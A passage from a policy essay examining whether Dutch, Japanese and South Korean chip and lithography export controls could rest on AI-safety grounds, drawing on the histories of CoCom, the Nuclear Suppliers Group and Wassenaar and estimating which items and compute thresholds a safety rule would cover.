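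DutchNews.nl noted a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government had acted under American pressure. Van Leeuwen was asked in parliament whether the Americans had requested the move, but he declined to discuss talks with allies. He had been Rutte's national security adviser during the negotiations, so he would have known.

This record fits a government that restricted sales because Washington wanted it to and tried to limit the cost, but it also fits one that had lost track of its own policy. Dylan reports that the two countries agreed on the timetable in advance, and that the volume of ASML's sales surprised the Dutch government. One former American official thought the Dutch commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". A government convinced that every additional machine increased a grave danger would have watched total sales more closely.

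The sales continued, and in 2024 Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's immersion DUV sales, by Dylan's figures. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) warns that Chinese factories already use such machines to make small numbers of near-frontier chips, and could eventually produce Huawei's AI chips at scale. The Dutch rules had not covered many of these machines, either because they were older models or because the Dutch wanted a narrow measure.

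### The reasons Dutch ministers gave

In March 2023 the Dutch government (2023) set out three goals for controls on chip technology and said that officials would weigh each licence application against all of them. The later documents concentrate on the first goal. Dutch ministers never told parliament that Washington had forced them to act.

| Date | Occasion | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Letter announcing the controls | Preventing undesired uses such as weapons; avoiding strategic dependence; keeping Dutch technological leadership |
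| June 2023 | Note explaining the first rule | Advanced weapons; weapons of mass destruction; other long-term effects on security |
| February 2024 | Answers about the revoked licence | Military use; China's interest in foreign expertise, including Dutch knowledge of lithography |
| September 2024 | Note explaining the extension to older machines | Advanced military applications |
| May 2026 | Answers about the MATCH Act | Non-proliferation; preventing undesired end use |

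Avoiding dependence and keeping technological leadership are economic as well as military goals, and a government can have both without American pressure. These goals suggest that the Dutch had their own reasons to control the technology, even if they would have acted later or less strictly without Washington. In the letter, the government also lists talks with "international partners" among the reasons for the new measures, which is about as close as it comes to acknowledging American influence.

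None of the five documents mentions a danger from AI. The 2023 note in the Staatscourant refers to "other, significant implications" for the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, but does not explain what they are. Nothing suggests that the phrase was meant to include AI catastrophe, though a later minister could read it that way. The Dutch government's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), which extended the rule to older immersion machines, cites only military use. "Non-proliferation", in the answers from Sjoerdsma (2026), most naturally refers to weapons, since the answers do not mention the spread of AI systems.

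One of the official reasons for the controls could outlast the rivalry with China. In its 2023 announcement, the Government of the Netherlands said the country bears an "extra responsibility" because of its leading position in chipmaking equipment. The government was writing about military applications, but a sole supplier of machines that others could use to build dangerous AI would have the same kind of responsibility. Dutch ministers could therefore keep the controls on safety grounds under the same principle, if they accepted that AI itself is one of the dangers it covers.

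American pressure and the reasons ministers gave for the controls are compatible. The pressure explains the timing better than anything ministers told parliament, while the stated reasons show what ministers thought they could defend at home. Ministers could still cite those reasons if the pressure ended, but little in the record suggests that the reasons alone would have led to the controls.

### Japan

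Japan at first said even less about the deal. A month after it, the trade ministry had not officially announced any new controls on chipmaking equipment (Mayer Brown, 2023). CSIS thought all three governments were probably keeping quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said when he presented the rules at the end of March 2023 that they would keep advanced technology out of military use and were not aimed at any particular country. He also said Japan had a responsibility as a holder of such technology. The Dutch position was similar, and neither was based on a danger from AI itself.

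Park writes that the United States also persuaded Japan to restrict its exports, and that some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo worried about provoking Beijing and losing Chinese customers. But the Japanese government was more receptive than the Dutch. Japan's cabinet had called China its greatest strategic challenge a month before the deal.

Under the deal, Japan would give up future business as well as existing sales. CSIS explains that Japanese and Dutch toolmakers had seen little profit in competing with American companies in the categories the Americans dominated. Once the American companies had to leave the Chinese market, a Japanese or Dutch company that developed similar tools could have had that market to itself. With such a supplier, China might have recovered in a year or two instead of decades.

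In December 2022, Washington put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List, which CSIS thinks probably helped persuade Japan and the Netherlands to join the controls. SMEE would find it harder to buy foreign parts, so the allies had less reason to fear that their restraint would create a strong Chinese competitor. A safety rationale would probably need to come with a similar commercial reassurance.

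Japan has never announced a presumption of denial for sales to China. One might expect a government that mainly feared Chinese military power to refuse such sales openly, so the omission could be a sign that Tokyo wanted to protect its exporters. It could also be a way to refuse sales without a public confrontation. CSIS points out that the Dutch could switch from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without publishing the change, and Japan might do the same. Japan's record of approvals and refusals would be better evidence of its motives than the wording of its rule.

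Japan's relations with China have become much worse since Takaichi's comments about Taiwan in November 2025. Japan had left China's name out of its chip rules partly to avoid retaliation. China has now retaliated to some extent over the Taiwan comments, so leaving its name out protects Japan less than it did. However, Beijing can still escalate, and Japanese companies still need Chinese customers and raw materials.

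Japan's quarrel with China makes it more likely that Japan will keep its controls, but harder to tell why. While the quarrel lasts, fear of China is enough to explain a strict licensing policy, so the policy would not be evidence that Tokyo is worried about AI. If Japan kept refusing licences after relations improved, that would be stronger evidence, though it might still be protecting its industry.

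### South Korea and its factories in China

South Korea has not adopted controls on chipmaking equipment at the American level, so it has no rule comparable to the Dutch and Japanese ones and no official explanation of one. The best clue to its reasons is that its companies run memory plants in China that depend on American tools, spare parts and servicing. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian.

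After the American rules of October 2022, one-year authorisations kept the plants supplied. In February 2023 Estevez said at CSIS that the next step would probably be "a cap on the levels that they can grow to in China". For storage memory, this could mean a limit on the number of layers in a chip, set partly according to how far Chinese companies had advanced. Later that year the plants' owners got open-ended waivers, which yearly licences have now replaced.

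A memory plant has to keep moving to newer generations of memory chips to compete. If Washington lets a Korean company maintain its Chinese factory but not upgrade it, the factory can run for years while losing much of its value. At each renewal of a yearly licence, American officials can reconsider how much upgrading to allow, which gives them an opportunity to ask Seoul for something.

China can damage the same factories. It could delay permits or encourage customers to buy elsewhere, and it has punished South Korea's economy before. The factories therefore give both the United States and China leverage over South Korea. By obeying American rules and adopting as few of its own as possible, the South Korean government can cooperate with Washington and tell Beijing that the decision was American. Dylan makes a similar point about the months when ASML needed an American licence for its older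 immersion machines.

South Korea also had less to contribute on equipment. The machines that American officials most wanted to keep out of China came from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, while Korea's main strength is memory chips. Washington could restrict exports of those chips through the foreign direct product rule, without a new Korean law.

The American rules of December 2024 gave South Korea a reason to reconsider its export controls, because equivalent controls might have earned it the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands received. Korean toolmakers would then have followed their own government's export rules. A year later, South Korea still did not have the exemption.

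Domestic politics may explain part of the delay. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law the day after the American rules came out. Parliament impeached him within two weeks, leaving the country without an elected president in charge until Lee Jae-myung won the June 2025 election. But Lee's government did not secure the exemption in its first months either. It joined Pax Silica, which did not require it to stop selling anything to China.

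South Korea is therefore the ally where export controls depend most directly on Washington. Because of HBM, it is also the ally whose exports are most closely tied to AI. If the United States dropped its HBM rule, South Korea would have to create its own, while the Dutch and Japanese could simply keep their existing restrictions. South Korea would need to be much more worried about AI to create a rule than a government would to keep one.

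### Where AI risk does appear

The Dutch government has discussed dangers from AI other than military use, but mostly in documents separate from those on chip controls. Parliament files letters on chip controls under arms export policy and letters on AI under information and communication technology.

Three Dutch members of parliament, Six Dijkstra, Ceder and Rajkowski (2024), proposed a motion warning that people could lose control of advanced autonomous systems. They asked the government for an international strategy to counter the development and use of disruptive autonomous systems worldwide, so their loss-of-control argument was aimed at every country. An amended version of the motion led to a strategy, which ministers Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026) presented in a letter in July 2026. Sjoerdsma is also responsible for chip export licences.

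The Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* lists cyberattacks and disinformation among the possible misuses of AI, and also mentions systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably. It warns that AI is developing faster than countries can agree on its responsible use. It describes the Dutch chip industry's role in the AI supply chain as "indispensable" and as a source of economic and diplomatic advantages. It also plans to reduce the risks around strategic AI capabilities, which it treats as a matter of Dutch and European sovereignty. Sovereignty could justify either protecting ASML's technology or selling more of it to keep the Netherlands indispensable.

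In June 2026, a Dutch parliamentary committee asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than people, and at what point it would stop further development. The state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), answered that the cabinet does not plan around a single scenario. Aerdts pointed to the European AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and said there is no limit at which AI development is banned. The answer did not mention ASML or export controls.

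This is stronger evidence than the absence of AI safety from the export rules. Officials write the reasons for an export control partly to show that they have the legal power to impose it. According to CSIS, the American rules of October 2022 focused on weapons of mass destruction because many countries have the legal power to control exports for few other reasons. A Dutch official who worried about AI might still have justified the controls by citing military use.

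Suppose that such an official would leave AI out of the explanation four times in five, while an official with no such worry would always leave it out. Someone who started with even odds that the worry existed should lower the probability only slightly after reading an explanation without it:

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44 percent

A direct question about AI surpassing people is different, because a cabinet that saw chip controls as a safety measure would be more likely to mention them in reply. If it would do so half the time, the same calculation gives a 33 percent chance that the cabinet sees them that way. These numbers are only illustrative, and Aerdts does not run export licensing. But the absence of chip controls from the answer makes it less likely that the Dutch government privately regards them as protection against an AI catastrophe.

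This evidence does not rule out a change of mind. The interviews and most of the licensing record date from before the rapid progress that led Amodei to call for a slowdown. They also concern the decision to adopt controls, when ASML was about to lose sales it had been counting on, and keeping the controls would be a different decision. The Dutch rule of 2023 has no expiry date, so a cautious minister could leave it alone, and companies may already have adjusted to the lost business. But the minister would still have to refuse particular sales that ASML wanted to make, possibly after Washington had stopped objecting. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government has yet had to refuse sales for AI safety alone.

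## Whether export regimes that name no enemy last

Controls based on AI safety would have to hold without a common enemy, and some export controls already do. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement are supplier regimes, groups of exporting countries that each agree on a list of sensitive goods and require licences for them whoever the buyer is. All four still operate, while CoCom, the Cold War committee that kept technology from the Soviet bloc, closed in 1994, soon after its main target had disappeared.

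CoCom, which targeted the communist bloc, lasted 45 years, longer than three of the four regimes that name no enemy have so far. Its members also had more power to stop each other's sales. The survival of the four regimes therefore seems weaker evidence for controls that name no enemy than it first appears.

### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies set up CoCom (the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) in 1949. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Lipson (1999), in *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, describes weekly consultations in a basement room of an American embassy annex in Paris. The members never signed a treaty, partly because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

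CoCom had separate lists for nuclear goods, weapons, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. The industrial list caused the most quarrels. Decisions on the lists' contents and on individual sales had to be unanimous (Bown 2023), so any member could veto another member's sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc.

A government could ask for an exception by arguing that an item had lost its military value or was unlikely to reach the military. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The United States also asked for exceptions, and the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of their missiles. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington persuaded the other members to allow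 no exceptions, according to the National Academies.

CoCom's strictness therefore depended on how afraid its members were, even though the enemy stayed the same. Its treatment of China varied too. In 1952, during the Korean War, members set up a separate committee with tougher controls on China. They merged it into CoCom in 1957 because Britain, France and the United States could not agree on how tough to be, as Fischer recounts.

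It is hard to tell how much CoCom achieved. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. A lead that long would be more than enough for the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. But Soviet spies obtained a great deal of Western technology, and Lind and Mastanduno argue that Soviet industry held itself back by failing to make good use of it. Chinese companies are much better at using foreign technology.

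### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned arms maker Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. The buyer was a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. The machines could cut smoother propellers, which made Soviet submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track.

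Toshiba had at first turned the Soviets down, but it reconsidered after learning that French companies were already selling them similar machines. The French government defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well". France's breach gave Toshiba an excuse to sell, which weakened the rule further. ASML could use the same excuse to sell immersion machines if Nikon started selling them freely.

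The sale became a scandal in 1987. Japan's cabinet approved a major revision of the export law after only weeks of discussion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan moves swiftly to tighten control of technology transfers*. While Congress was considering sanctions, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Japanese government had also promised to increase its export control staff from 40 to 80. An American government paper that the CIA later released called such improvements by the allies the best way to prevent another illegal sale.

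Japan had strong reasons to act because its own company had visibly damaged a shared defence and Washington might punish it. An AI catastrophe would be much harder to trace to an export. A lithography machine makes chips for many customers, and one of them might train a dangerous model years later. Without a clear link between the sale and the harm, the exporting country would face less pressure to tighten its rules.

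### What happened when the target disappeared

Support for CoCom was weakening before the Soviet Union collapsed. In May 1990 the United States proposed cutting CoCom's control lists to a core of important items. Europeans welcomed this, according to the National Academies, and many, especially Germans, saw the East as a promising market.

The National Academies then suggested a different purpose for CoCom. Its members would control a much shorter list of goods and approve sales if the buyer accepted conditions on end use that CoCom could verify, instead of treating sales as exceptions to an embargo. This resembles Belfield's plan for AI chips, in which countries earn access by passing safety checks.

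In November 1993 the members decided to close CoCom instead, and it closed on 31 March 1994. Lipson gives several reasons. Governments worried about their companies' competitiveness and thought the United States dominated the committee. The Americans had also come to believe that the embargo was holding back market reforms in Russia and the conversion of its arms factories to civilian work. After a thaw with China, governments might similarly argue that selling it chips could help the better relations last.

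After CoCom ended, it had no successor for more than two years, a period some people called "NoCom", but states went on observing its rules at their own discretion. The Wassenaar Arrangement then adopted much of the design of CoCom's lists. The Dutch and Japanese chip rules could survive an improvement in relations in the same way.

### The four regimes

| Regime | Began | What prompted it | Russia and China |
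|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | Both are members |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | Neither is a member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | The spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction | Russia is a member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | CoCom's end, and the discovery of how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced | Russia is a member |

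All four regimes decide by consensus and leave licensing to national governments. Their rules are politically but not legally binding, and members share information about licences they have refused, according to SIPRI.

India built its 1974 nuclear device partly with technology that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven countries, including the Soviet Union, met in London to tighten the conditions on nuclear exports. The Soviet Union was therefore helping the United States write nuclear export rules while CoCom was restricting what the West could sell to the Soviets. This is the best evidence that rivals can maintain shared export controls when both fear the spread of the same thing. The group that met in London became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

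The Australia Group covers goods useful for chemical and biological weapons. Western companies, especially German ones, had helped Iraq's chemical weapons programme, so governments had reason to harmonise their controls. Australia acts as the group's informal secretariat. The group is the only one of the four regimes that does not include Russia, so Russia cannot obstruct it from inside.

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime more out of a general worry about missiles than in response to one event. According to CSIS, the regime requires members to have catch-all controls on goods that may help deliver weapons of mass destruction.

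Wassenaar covers conventional weapons and a broad range of goods with both civilian and military uses, including some chipmaking machines. It had 33 founding members and now has 42. The United States wanted Russia to give up arms sales to Iran before joining. European governments thought the regime would lack legitimacy without Russia, and the United States eventually agreed to let Russia join the talks.

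Wassenaar's founding document states that "This arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states". Lipson thinks the arrangement named no target partly to distinguish itself from CoCom and partly because members disagreed about which countries to treat as pariahs. Members did informally single out Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

### What happens after a refusal

A refusal achieves little if another country makes the sale, so each regime needs a way to discourage undercutting. Suppose the Netherlands refuses to sell a Chinese factory an immersion machine, and the factory turns to Nikon. The consequences would depend on which regime's rules the two governments followed:

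- Under CoCom's rules, the Netherlands could veto the Japanese sale.
- Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules for dual-use goods, Japan would have to consult the Netherlands before approving the sale.
- Under Wassenaar's rules, Japan could approve the sale and tell the Netherlands up to 60 days later.

Wassenaar's rule applies only if the item is essentially identical to one that another member has refused to sell to the same buyer country within the past three years. Disagreement over it also nearly prevented the regime from starting. At a meeting in April 1996, the Russian delegates wanted to report such sales only after completing them, while the others wanted notice when a government issued the licence. According to one report Lipson cites, Russia hoped to use other countries' refusals as leads for its own sales.

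Each rule requires some trust. If the Netherlands tells Japan that it has refused to sell a machine, it also reveals that a customer is looking for one. That is fairly safe if Japan agrees with the reason for refusing, but otherwise Japan might make the sale itself.

### The exception for India

From 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules kept India out of most nuclear trade because it would not open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. In 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civilian nuclear cooperation, and in 2008 the group made an exception that let members sell to India's civilian facilities under international inspection. India had promised to separate these facilities from its military ones, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and follow the group's export rules.

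The exception suggests that a powerful member can get a friendly country exempted from a supposedly neutral rule. But every other member had to consent, including China, and India accepted some inspections and restrictions in return. The group has still rejected India's applications to join because India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A safety regime for chips would probably face similar requests for exemptions, perhaps from Washington on behalf of a Gulf state that wanted large data centres without passing all the safety checks.

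The group's ordinary rules are not fully neutral either. They require full inspections only of countries that the NPT classes as non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaty exempts countries that tested a bomb before 1967, including the United States, Russia and China. If an AI regime exempted countries that already had advanced AI, China would probably qualify. ASML could then sell it machines while refusing them to countries that posed much less of a threat to the Netherlands. Such a regime would follow the nuclear model closely but drop the main restriction in today's allied chip controls, which is on sales to China.

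### Russia's veto

Since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its membership to block new items from the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the missile regime and Wassenaar. Even before that, adding a technology to Wassenaar's lists could take up to three years. Some arithmetic shows why a large group is slow even when nobody is trying to obstruct it. If members decide independently and each is equally likely to accept a proposal, then

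chance of agreement = (chance that one member accepts) ^ number of members

Unanimous agreement is impossible if even one member is determined to object. If each member independently has a 99 percent chance of agreeing, a group of three countries will reach unanimity 97 percent of the time, but a group of 42 will reach it only 66 percent of the time.

The same requirement protects items already on the lists, because Russia cannot remove one without everyone else's consent. The requirement therefore makes the lists durable but increasingly out of date. At the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite, developers would need only 1/27 as much computing power to achieve the same AI ability by the end of a three-year listing process.

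The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot expel Russia, because there is no procedure for expulsion and any decision to expel would need Russia's vote, as CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* points out. A new regime would also be difficult to create, because many countries' laws rely on the existing Wassenaar lists.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

Governments have mostly worked around Russia. In the practice known as "Wassenaar minus one", countries that agree on a control each add it to their national list without waiting for Wassenaar to adopt it. Their lists then match, at least roughly, without the countries forming a new organisation.

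France put national controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February 2024. Britain followed in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. On 6 September the United States published its own controls on 24 technologies. To encourage other countries to match them, it let exporters send an item without an American licence to any country that had equivalent controls on it. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia qualified for at least some items, but South Korea did not.

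The European Union later took a similar step, adding chipmaking machines, quantum computers and several other technologies to its common list. Holland High Tech, a Dutch industry network, cites a Financial Times report that this was the first time since the 2022 invasion that the European Commission had acted without international consensus.

SIPRI notes that Wassenaar members still used the regime to discuss controls on semiconductors and quantum computers that they later adopted outside it. Officials who can no longer agree on a common list can still compare technical definitions, which makes it easier to match their national lists.

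Allies could use the same method for AI safety. A government could put a machine or chip on its national list and ask others to do the same, without signing a treaty or naming China. No single country could block the rest. But any country could drop the item when its government changed, and no clear rule stops one country from approving a sale that another has refused. The main incentive to take part comes from American licensing, so the practice might also weaken if Washington lost interest.

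Allies can put the same items on their export control lists for different reasons. The Netherlands could list a chipmaking machine for military reasons, while Japan could list it for fear of an AI catastrophe. They would cooperate well until they faced a buyer that worried only one of them.

### Surviving and restraining

A regime can survive for decades without preventing much. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was inactive from 1978 to 1991, although its guidelines stayed in force. During those years Iraq pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme by buying dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and using them to make equipment that was covered. The group survived long enough to correct this mistake in 1992, when it added a second list for dual-use goods and the rule on consulting before undercutting, but it acted only after the danger had become obvious.

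Some EUV machines are on Wassenaar's list, but Lind and Mastanduno point out that members have no obligation to withhold them from any particular country. The Dutch government kept them from China by refusing export licences under American pressure. Wassenaar helped put the machines under export control, but the refusal came from concerns that its rules do not mention.

Defenders of neutral controls can reply that refusals are a poor measure of success. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says almost all its members' refusals have involved countries with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. Most other buyers got what they wanted after accepting the conditions. A regime that persuades buyers to accept inspections may prevent more harm than one that refuses many sales, especially if the buyers would otherwise have made the goods themselves.

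Neutrality also helps regimes grow. According to SIPRI, India and Mexico once suspected the regimes of withholding advanced technology from them, but later joined one or more. CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted controls similar to Wassenaar's without joining. Countries would have found it harder to copy a list whose declared purpose was to weaken one of their trading partners.

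The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that this openness did serious harm. Regimes admitted countries with bad export records, hoping they would improve, and Russia used its access to Western technology to strengthen its military. China also benefited from the non-discriminatory approach. The Center suggests bringing back parts of CoCom and blocking transfers to both countries. Wolf and Weinstein also want a new regime, and think the allied response to Russia's invasion has created an opportunity for one.

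Lind and Mastanduno disagree, arguing that a formal group aimed at China would force its members to choose sides in public, and that some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join. The United States would then have to threaten its allies to make the controls work. CoCom had the same problem in the early 1980s, when Washington applied sanctions to European companies over a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions.

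Ford's *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Ford considers the nonproliferation of weapons of mass destruction "still viable" but thinks the post-Cold War controls on advanced conventional weapons are not fit for purpose. Neutral rules seem to work best when members agree that the spread of a weapon is bad in itself. They work less well for goods like fighter aircraft or computers, which most governments consider dangerous only in some countries' hands, and governments disagree about which countries those are.

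AI could belong in either category. The nuclear regime is the natural model for someone who fears losing control of AI. Export controls are likely to run into Wassenaar's problem if their supporters fear Chinese military AI but trust American developers. Most allied governments have so far talked about advanced chips in this second way.

### Testing AI chips and chipmaking machines

The record of these regimes suggests that a neutral control is more likely to last when a treaty or taboo supports the list, civilian trade loses little, there are few suppliers, and each government is free to make its own decisions. AI chips and chipmaking machines meet some of these conditions much better than others.

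**A treaty or taboo.** The NPT bans exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, without safeguards. The treaty does not define that equipment, so 15 states began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to draw up a list. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the resulting Zangger Committee has 39 members, including Russia and China. Its decisions are not binding, but they interpret a binding treaty obligation. Lipson also thinks states accept tighter limits on weapons of mass destruction than on the goods Wassenaar covers because norms against those weapons are strong.

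AI has no comparable treaty, and few people think that having a powerful AI system is shameful in the way that using nerve gas is. Governments could still draw on an existing taboo. No treaty bans missiles in general, but the missile regime draws support from the norm against the weapons that missiles can carry. Chip controls could similarly rely on the fear that AI will help people make biological weapons. That would do little for the risk of losing control of AI, because no older taboo covers it.

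An AI catastrophe or near miss might lead governments to create an export regime that names no enemy. However, India's nuclear test and Iraq's chemical attacks led to supplier regimes partly because exports had clearly contributed to both. If an American company lost control of a model it had trained in the United States, governments might regulate developers without considering export licences.

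An export regime that names no enemy is more likely to last if civilian buyers lose little under it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group can describe cooperation as the principle and restrictions as the exception because a country that wants nuclear power can accept inspections and then buy a reactor. AI chip controls could also keep these losses small if buyers had a similar way to qualify, but no agency yet inspects AI developers on behalf of chip exporters.

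Chipmaking machines are harder to monitor. An inspector can check whether a reactor's fuel has gone missing, but a factory can switch from phone chips to AI chips without anything leaving the building, so inspectors would have to track the chips after they left the factory. Until they could do so reliably, a cautious government would have to refuse to export the machines and accept the loss to civilian industry, the kind of loss that most divided CoCom's members.

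Chips and chipmaking machines, especially EUV machines, meet the condition of having few suppliers very well. Fischer cites an estimate that American companies and government agencies produced about 70 percent of the world's cutting-edge technology in the 1970s. ASML's share of the EUV market is even larger.

This advantage can disappear when controlled goods become widely available. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, as the Economist put it, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places". The Nuclear Suppliers Group's technical experts discuss dropping controls on items that have become too widely available, according to *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from the Vienna research centre VCDNP.

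If Chinese companies learn to make good immersion machines, controls that exclude China will lose much of their effect. A neutral regime could then invite China to join as a supplier, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did, but a regime meant to hold China back could not. Neutrality would therefore become more useful as the allies' monopoly weakened, if China also wanted to keep the machines from spreading.

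The allied chip controls already leave discretion to national governments, and the Dutch government insists on this. A national government can also revise its control list every year, which matters because AI changes so fast.

The drawback is that each government can also drop its controls whenever it likes. To discourage that, the Netherlands and Japan could adopt the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule and consult each other before selling immersion lithography machines that the other had refused to sell. They would not need a treaty, a named enemy or anyone else's consent, but the rule would apply only while at least one of them was still refusing to sell.

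## Which chips and machines a safety rationale would cover

To coordinate export controls for AI safety, the Netherlands and Japan would first have to agree on what to control. Their current lists are mostly based on what would hold back Chinese chipmaking. For AI safety, they would have to judge whether withholding each item would make an AI catastrophe less likely, which depends on how the catastrophe would happen.

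### What each danger requires

A developer might lose control of a system it is training. Limiting how many chips one developer can connect would reduce this danger, because training at the frontier takes thousands of chips working together for months. The largest training runs have probably now passed 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the number of operations used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

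Large-scale use of a finished model is a different danger. Somebody might run thousands of copies at once to attack computer networks or to speed up work on a more dangerous successor. Each copy needs only a few chips, so the harm depends on the total number of chips and how good they are at running models. Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a government that looked only at raw speed would have underestimated the growth.

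A small group could also misuse a single copy, for instance to design a pathogen. Barnett puts the weights of the best openly released models at around 1 terabyte. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025 and have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them, enough to hold such a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, so if a dangerous model were available to download, even that treaty would not stop a well-funded group from running it. Export controls could help only before that point, by making it harder for anyone to train the model.

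### From lithography machines to rented chips

**EUV machines** matter for both training and large-scale use because the most advanced AI chips depend on them. However, refusing to sell one takes years to have an effect. According to Scher and his co-authors, TSMC makes most AI chips on versions of its 5-nanometre process, probably in only two or three plants. A safety rule for EUV would therefore have to cover a few plants that supply Nvidia and that the current controls don't restrict.

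Immersion DUV machines are harder to classify. Chinese plants use them to make some AI processors, but the same machines print chips for cars and household appliances. A safety rule would depend on what a plant makes, but the MATCH Act would restrict immersion machines throughout China. Safety could justify a countrywide restriction only if nobody could check which chips a plant was producing, and the restriction would then have to apply to every country where that was true.

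Servicing deserves more attention than it gets in the allied rules. A sales ban doesn't affect machines already installed, but withdrawing engineers and spare parts gradually reduces their output. The exporting government can also restore service if, for example, a plant agrees to inspections, which makes servicing a good way to enforce conditions.

HBM fits the safety rationale better than any of the machines because it goes largely into AI chips. Restricting Korean HBM would therefore do less harm to people who have nothing to do with AI than restricting any other allied export. Scher and his co-authors suggest starting production monitoring with HBM and the plants that make and package AI processors.

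Restricting AI chips themselves would have the most direct effect, and buyers would feel a cut-off quickly because the chips are useful for only a few years. But American companies design most AI chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments have little say over their sale.

The safety case for restricting design software is weaker. Engineers use much the same programs for a phone chip as for an AI chip, and a finished design is useless without a plant that can make the chip. If controls on plants and memory worked, a software ban would add little to safety, though it could seriously damage China's chip industry.

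Ordinary chips from older production lines contribute to none of the three dangers. Even so, the draft treaty would restrict selling non-members any chip made at 28 nanometres or finer, whether or not it was for AI. Scher and his co-authors justify this on the grounds that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and that access to chips gives countries an incentive to join. A government acting alone on safety grounds would have little use for such a bargaining tool.

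Rented computing is as dangerous as owned computing. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese companies under American sanctions, used restricted Nvidia chips through a cloud company. But renting is easier to supervise than selling, because the provider keeps the hardware and can stop a customer's work.

| Item | Would restricting it limit dangerous training? | Large-scale use? | Misuse by a small group? | What only the rivalry rationale supports |
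|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Yes, after years | Yes, after years | No | Exempting friendly countries |
| Immersion DUV machines | Yes, at plants that make AI chips | Yes, at the same plants | No | Banning sales to plants that make only ordinary chips |
| Servicing | Yes, gradually | Yes, gradually | No | Cutting off plants that make only ordinary chips |
| HBM | Yes, fairly soon | Yes, fairly soon | Hardly | Refusing Chinese buyers who accept monitoring |
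| AI chips | Yes, soon | Yes, soon | Hardly | Refusing Chinese buyers who accept monitoring |
| Design software | A little | A little | No | Most of a ban |
| Ordinary chips from older lines | No | No | No | The whole control |
| Rented computing | Yes, at once | Yes, at once | Only if providers check small customers | Refusing customers because of their nationality |

A safety list would therefore add more to the allied controls than it removed. The Netherlands and Japan would keep their lithography rules, apply them strictly to friendly buyers too, and extend them to servicing. South Korea would need its own HBM rule. There would no longer be a case for denying machines to Chinese plants that demonstrably make chips for cars.

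### What sixteen chips can do in a year

Sixteen H100s can run a frontier model but are far too few to train one. Each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might use 40 percent of that in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster performs

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations a year

At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 500 years. The thresholds in the draft treaty are much lower.

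| Operations in the run | What the draft treaty does above this level | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Inspectors must approve and can monitor the run | 18 days |
| 10²³ | Bans further training of models that already exist | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | Bans all training | 5 years |
| 10²⁶ | Bans all training | 500 years |

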